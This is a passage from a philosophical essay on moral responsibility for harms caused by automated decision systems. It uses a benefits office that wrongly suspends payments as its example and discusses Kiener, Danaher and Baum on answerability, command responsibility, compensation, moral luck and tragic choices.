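The manager didn't cause the suspension alone. An analyst at the provider left ferries out of the data, a salesperson called the data complete, and a minister demanded savings by April. This is the problem of many hands, which Kiener (2023) lists in *Moral Responsibility, AI, and Complex Collectives* as one reason scholars expect responsibility gaps. The manager might hope to be blamed less because of it.

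Kiener's theory doesn't help her in this way. He imagines Carol, an engineer whose software speeds a car up when its sensors detect a clear road, and Dan, the car's owner, who has bought fuel-saving tyres that grip badly in the wet. One foggy day, the software mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road, the car speeds up, the tyres lose their grip, and the car crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan must each answer for the whole crash, because a person's responsibility doesn't shrink when more people share it. Someone who contributed more may have a stronger obligation to answer, or be the right person to ask first, but this doesn't excuse the others.

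The theory does excuse people whose mistakes had no effect. If an appeals officer would have upheld the family's suspension but never received their appeal, he has no part in what happened to them. Kiener leaves omissions aside, so it is less clear what the theory implies about people who failed to act when they should have. That gap is awkward for a theory of oversight, because overseers typically fail by not checking.

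Baum and colleagues partly fill the gap by distinguishing three cases. In the first, the manager set reasonable rules and checked the results properly, but the family still lost their money. She must answer to them for the loss, but nobody should blame her.

In the second, she was negligent. Perhaps she never asked which journeys the data left out, or the investigators reported several ferry families in March and she didn't read the report. If she has no excuse, she is to blame in the ordinary way.

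In the third case, the manager's rules were reasonable but the system failed to follow them. Suppose she had told it to ignore a missing return flight whenever a family had booked a ferry, and a software update deleted the instruction. The provider is then answerable for the harm, because it built a system that did not follow its user's instructions. Baum and colleagues think that the manager and the provider can each be fully answerable for the same harm.

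They limit their account to one person who supervises one or more systems. They expect responsibility to be harder to assign if several people share the decisions or an institution is in charge, which is usually the case in real offices. If a committee of five had voted for the 2% rate, Kiener's treatment of Carol and Dan suggests that every member who voted for it would owe the family an answer. Members who voted against it could fairly say that they had tried to prevent the harm, though they might still have to explain why they then administered the rule.

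### The commander's responsibility

Armies have long dealt with the problem of many hands by holding commanders responsible for their troops. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, examines this responsibility when a commander relies on an ally's AI. In its example, the system recommends a target with a confidence of 0.94, and the commander has 90 seconds to authorise the strike. The commander did not build the system and can't fully audit it. The article argues that published Australian doctrine does not yet define the standard a commander must meet in this position.

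It points to the law of command responsibility in Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires commanders to act to prevent breaches by people under their control. Commanders may be responsible for a subordinate's crime if they knew about it, or had information from which they should have known, and did not take the feasible steps to stop it.

By analogy, the manager would be responsible if she should have learned about the ferry families from her investigators' reports and did nothing. But that is negligence again, so command responsibility adds little if her rules were reasonable. The law also assumes that a subordinate has committed a crime, which a computer program can't do. The stronger analogy is with a commander who knowingly accepts a high error rate, as Israeli officers reportedly did with Lavender, though the army disputes the figures. Responsibility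 then depends on the commander's own decision, and nobody has to find a guilty subordinate.

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), Danaher discusses a proposal to treat the senior managers of robotics companies like military commanders. The prospect of blame might make them more careful, as with Champagne and Tonkens's blank cheque. But he points to the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom an American military tribunal sentenced to death for his troops' crimes in the Philippines, even though communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know what they were doing. Many people think the verdict was unjust, and later versions of the doctrine of command responsibility are less strict. Danaher also worries that too strict a rule would discourage the development of useful robots, and that a loose network of developers may have no commander to hold responsible.

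The article on The Cove suggests a more practical measure, a record made after each strike that relies on AI. The unit would note which model it used, the model's confidence, what people had verified and whether anyone had doubts about the training data. The benefits office could keep a similar record whenever it changes a rule, so that somebody could look up who knew about the ferries if the family later asked.

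### An abundance of people to ask

Because so many people are answerable, Kiener sees an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap, but he admits that holding all of them answerable is impractical and that singling out a few seems arbitrary and unjust. The family, for example, might give up before they had questioned the analyst, the salesperson, the minister and the manager.

One solution is for someone to volunteer to answer for the system. Kiener suggests that a person who takes responsibility gives others permission to hold her answerable, so they do her no injustice by asking her first. The office could arrange this in advance by naming the manager, if she agrees, and giving her the authority to change the system's rules. She would then have to get explanations from the provider and pass them on. The provider would also remain answerable, but the family would know whom to contact.

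Kiener doesn't discuss how the manager would find time to answer everyone. If 1,000 families a week were each entitled to a ten-minute conversation, she would need about 167 hours a week. The office automated its decisions because there were too many to read, and it now makes more mistakes than she can explain. She could send everyone the same letter, but then the ferry family would not learn why the system had classified them as having left the country.

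With warning letters, about 300 families a week would still lose their money, and answering them would take 50 hours, which two people could manage. The time it takes to answer properly could also help the office set its limits, because the system is running too fast if it wrongs more people than its managers can answer to.

Kiener goes further and doubts that we need any other kind of responsibility once people reliably answer for the harms they cause, though he accepts that blame is sometimes right when their answers reveal a fault. He challenges believers in responsibility gaps to say what would still be missing. In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon argue that this is an old disagreement in a new setting. The answer depends largely on how important we think resentment and similar reactions to wrongdoing are. Someone who sees blame mainly as a way to get explanations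 and prevent repetition may be satisfied with Kiener's proposal, but someone who thinks victims are entitled to resent a wrongdoer will object that a faultless manager gives them nobody to resent.

Kiener seems right about answerability, which matters to a family who would otherwise hear only that the computer had decided. But the conclusion that there is "no gap" is too strong. It follows only if the family lacked nothing but an explanation, and they may also want someone to blame and someone to pay their rent.

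### Nobody to punish

Danaher calls the failure to satisfy the first of these desires a retribution gap. He argues that when something harms people, they look for a culprit who deserves to suffer for it. In experiments by the psychologists Carlsmith and Darley, people tended to match punishments to how wrong the act was and how blameworthy the person was, even if they said they cared more about deterrence. Danaher therefore expects that as robots cause more harm, people will want to punish someone but, for reasons like Sparrow's, will often find nobody who deserves it.

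Danaher anticipates the objection that if nobody deserves punishment, then nobody is getting away with anything, and a strict believer in retribution should have no complaint. He replies that the unsatisfied desire to punish is still dangerous. People may pick a scapegoat, or lose respect for a legal system that can't find anyone to punish. They may also take it out on the machine, like the sitcom character Basil Fawlty, who thrashes his broken-down car with a branch. Danaher worries that manufacturers could exploit this tendency by designing robots that attract the blame the company deserves. He also sees an opportunity for reformers who want criminal justice to focus less on retribution.

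Danaher's argument applies less well to the manager than to the makers of a robot. The makers may be surprised by what the robot has learned to do, but the manager reads a weekly report on how often her system is wrong. If the risk is unreasonable and she knows it, she is reckless, and Danaher agrees that recklessness can deserve retribution. Random samples therefore help to close the gap he describes, because they make it harder for the person in charge to plead ignorance. Refusing to look at the results to protect herself would also be a fault, because inspecting them is part of her duty.

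If the manager was merely careless, she deserves some blame, though Danaher thinks ordinary negligence is not enough to justify retribution. If her rules were reasonable, no one deserves blame. That may be hard on the family, but giving them an innocent person to blame would be no kinder.

### Who pays?

Danaher thinks it is much easier to make sure victims receive compensation. The law can make a company pay without proof of fault, make one person pay for what another did, or compensate victims from an insurance fund. Since 1979, Britain has paid fixed sums to people severely disabled by certain vaccines, without requiring them to show that anyone was careless.

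The benefits office could easily afford something similar out of the £4.9 million a week that its correct suspensions save. Giving every wronged family their arrears and another £500 would cost an extra £500,000. Compensation for the 400 ferry errors would cost £200,000 a week, so ferry records would probably be cheap by comparison.

Baum and colleagues say that strict answerability identifies people against whom victims can press a claim, but it doesn't settle who must pay or how much. The office owes a family whose payment stopped both an explanation and money. The family could receive a full and honest explanation from the manager and still face eviction, or they could receive £500 and never learn why the payment stopped.

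### Lucky and unlucky managers

Two managers can take equal care and have very different results. Suppose they run identical systems in two regions, and in each region 400 of the 50,000 weekly suspensions are ferry errors. Each manager checks 299 cases at random. The chance that a sample contains no ferry family is (1 − 0.008)²⁹⁹, or about 9%. The first manager finds two ferry families and fixes the rule. The second finds none and changes nothing, as the first would have done with the same sample. The following week, her system stops a payment to a family who then lose their flat.

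Philosophers speak of moral luck when the moral judgment of a person depends on things outside her control. Baum and colleagues accept that control over the rules changes where this luck enters but doesn't remove it. The manager is still subject to luck in whether her rules cover the cases that arise, though no longer in whether the machine gets one particular case right.

They argue that strict answerability at least stops people from treating bad luck as a fault. The second manager can show the family her sample, explain why it revealed nothing and avoid blame. But the two managers are still unequal, because under Kiener's theory people answer for harm they have caused. The first manager has no homeless family to answer to, while the second must explain herself to a family that may not want to hear about her sample. Baum and colleagues think that anyone who takes a role accepts some luck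 with it. That is reasonable for a well-paid manager who could have refused the job, but less so for a junior official who inherited someone else's rules.

The second manager also cannot blame bad luck for long. The chance that two weekly samples in a row contain no ferry family is less than 1 in 100. If families like this one are still losing their money a month later, her failure to stop it is probably due to something worse than bad luck.

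### Are some gaps worth having?

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, disagrees with the view that the office should close every gap it can. He focuses on tragic choices, in which a person can meet one obligation only by failing another. A doctor with time to save only one of two patients, aged 50 and 80, wrongs neither of them by choosing, but may feel guilty for years.

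Danaher describes three ways of coping. We can persuade ourselves that there was no real conflict, which is comforting but false. We can take responsibility for the choice, which builds character but exposes us to guilt and unfair blame. Or we can leave the choice to someone else, who then suffers in our place. He mentions social media moderators, who look at horrifying material so that the rest of us don't have to. A machine can make the choice without suffering. But people gain this benefit only if they accept that nobody has to bear full responsibility for what the machine chooses, because otherwise the guilt and blame return to whoever switched it on.

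Di Nucci denies that people lose any responsibility for a choice by delegating it, and thinks they should still bear the blame for tragic choices they hand over. Danaher replies that it can be entirely right to hand over a choice that has no good answer, as when two farmers ask an arbitrator to divide a piece of land. He also denies that people should bear so much blame for tragic choices in the first place.

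Another objection is that organisations will call their choices tragic to avoid responsibility by delegating them to a machine. Danaher takes this seriously, and would have organisations discuss openly, before delegating, whether the choice really is tragic and whether the system is reliable enough. If the system then did serious and unexpected harm, an insurance fund could compensate the victims. He also warns that people who delegate too many hard choices may get worse at making them.

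With those limits, Danaher's argument doesn't excuse the ferry family's suspension. They were entitled to their money, and the office could have found that out by sending a letter. Choosing the error rate is more like a tragic choice, since a cautious rule lets some fraud continue and a strict one hurts honest families. But Danaher sometimes prefers a system that doesn't reveal how it weighs such harms, because openness brings back the burden of choosing. In a public office, that would hide the policy from the people subject to it, whose claim to know it is stronger than a manager's wish to avoid that burden.

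A better case would be an emergency fund with enough money for only one of two equally desperate families. The office could let a program or a lottery choose, and no clerk would need to feel guilty about the family that got nothing. Somebody would still have to call that family and explain how the office had chosen.
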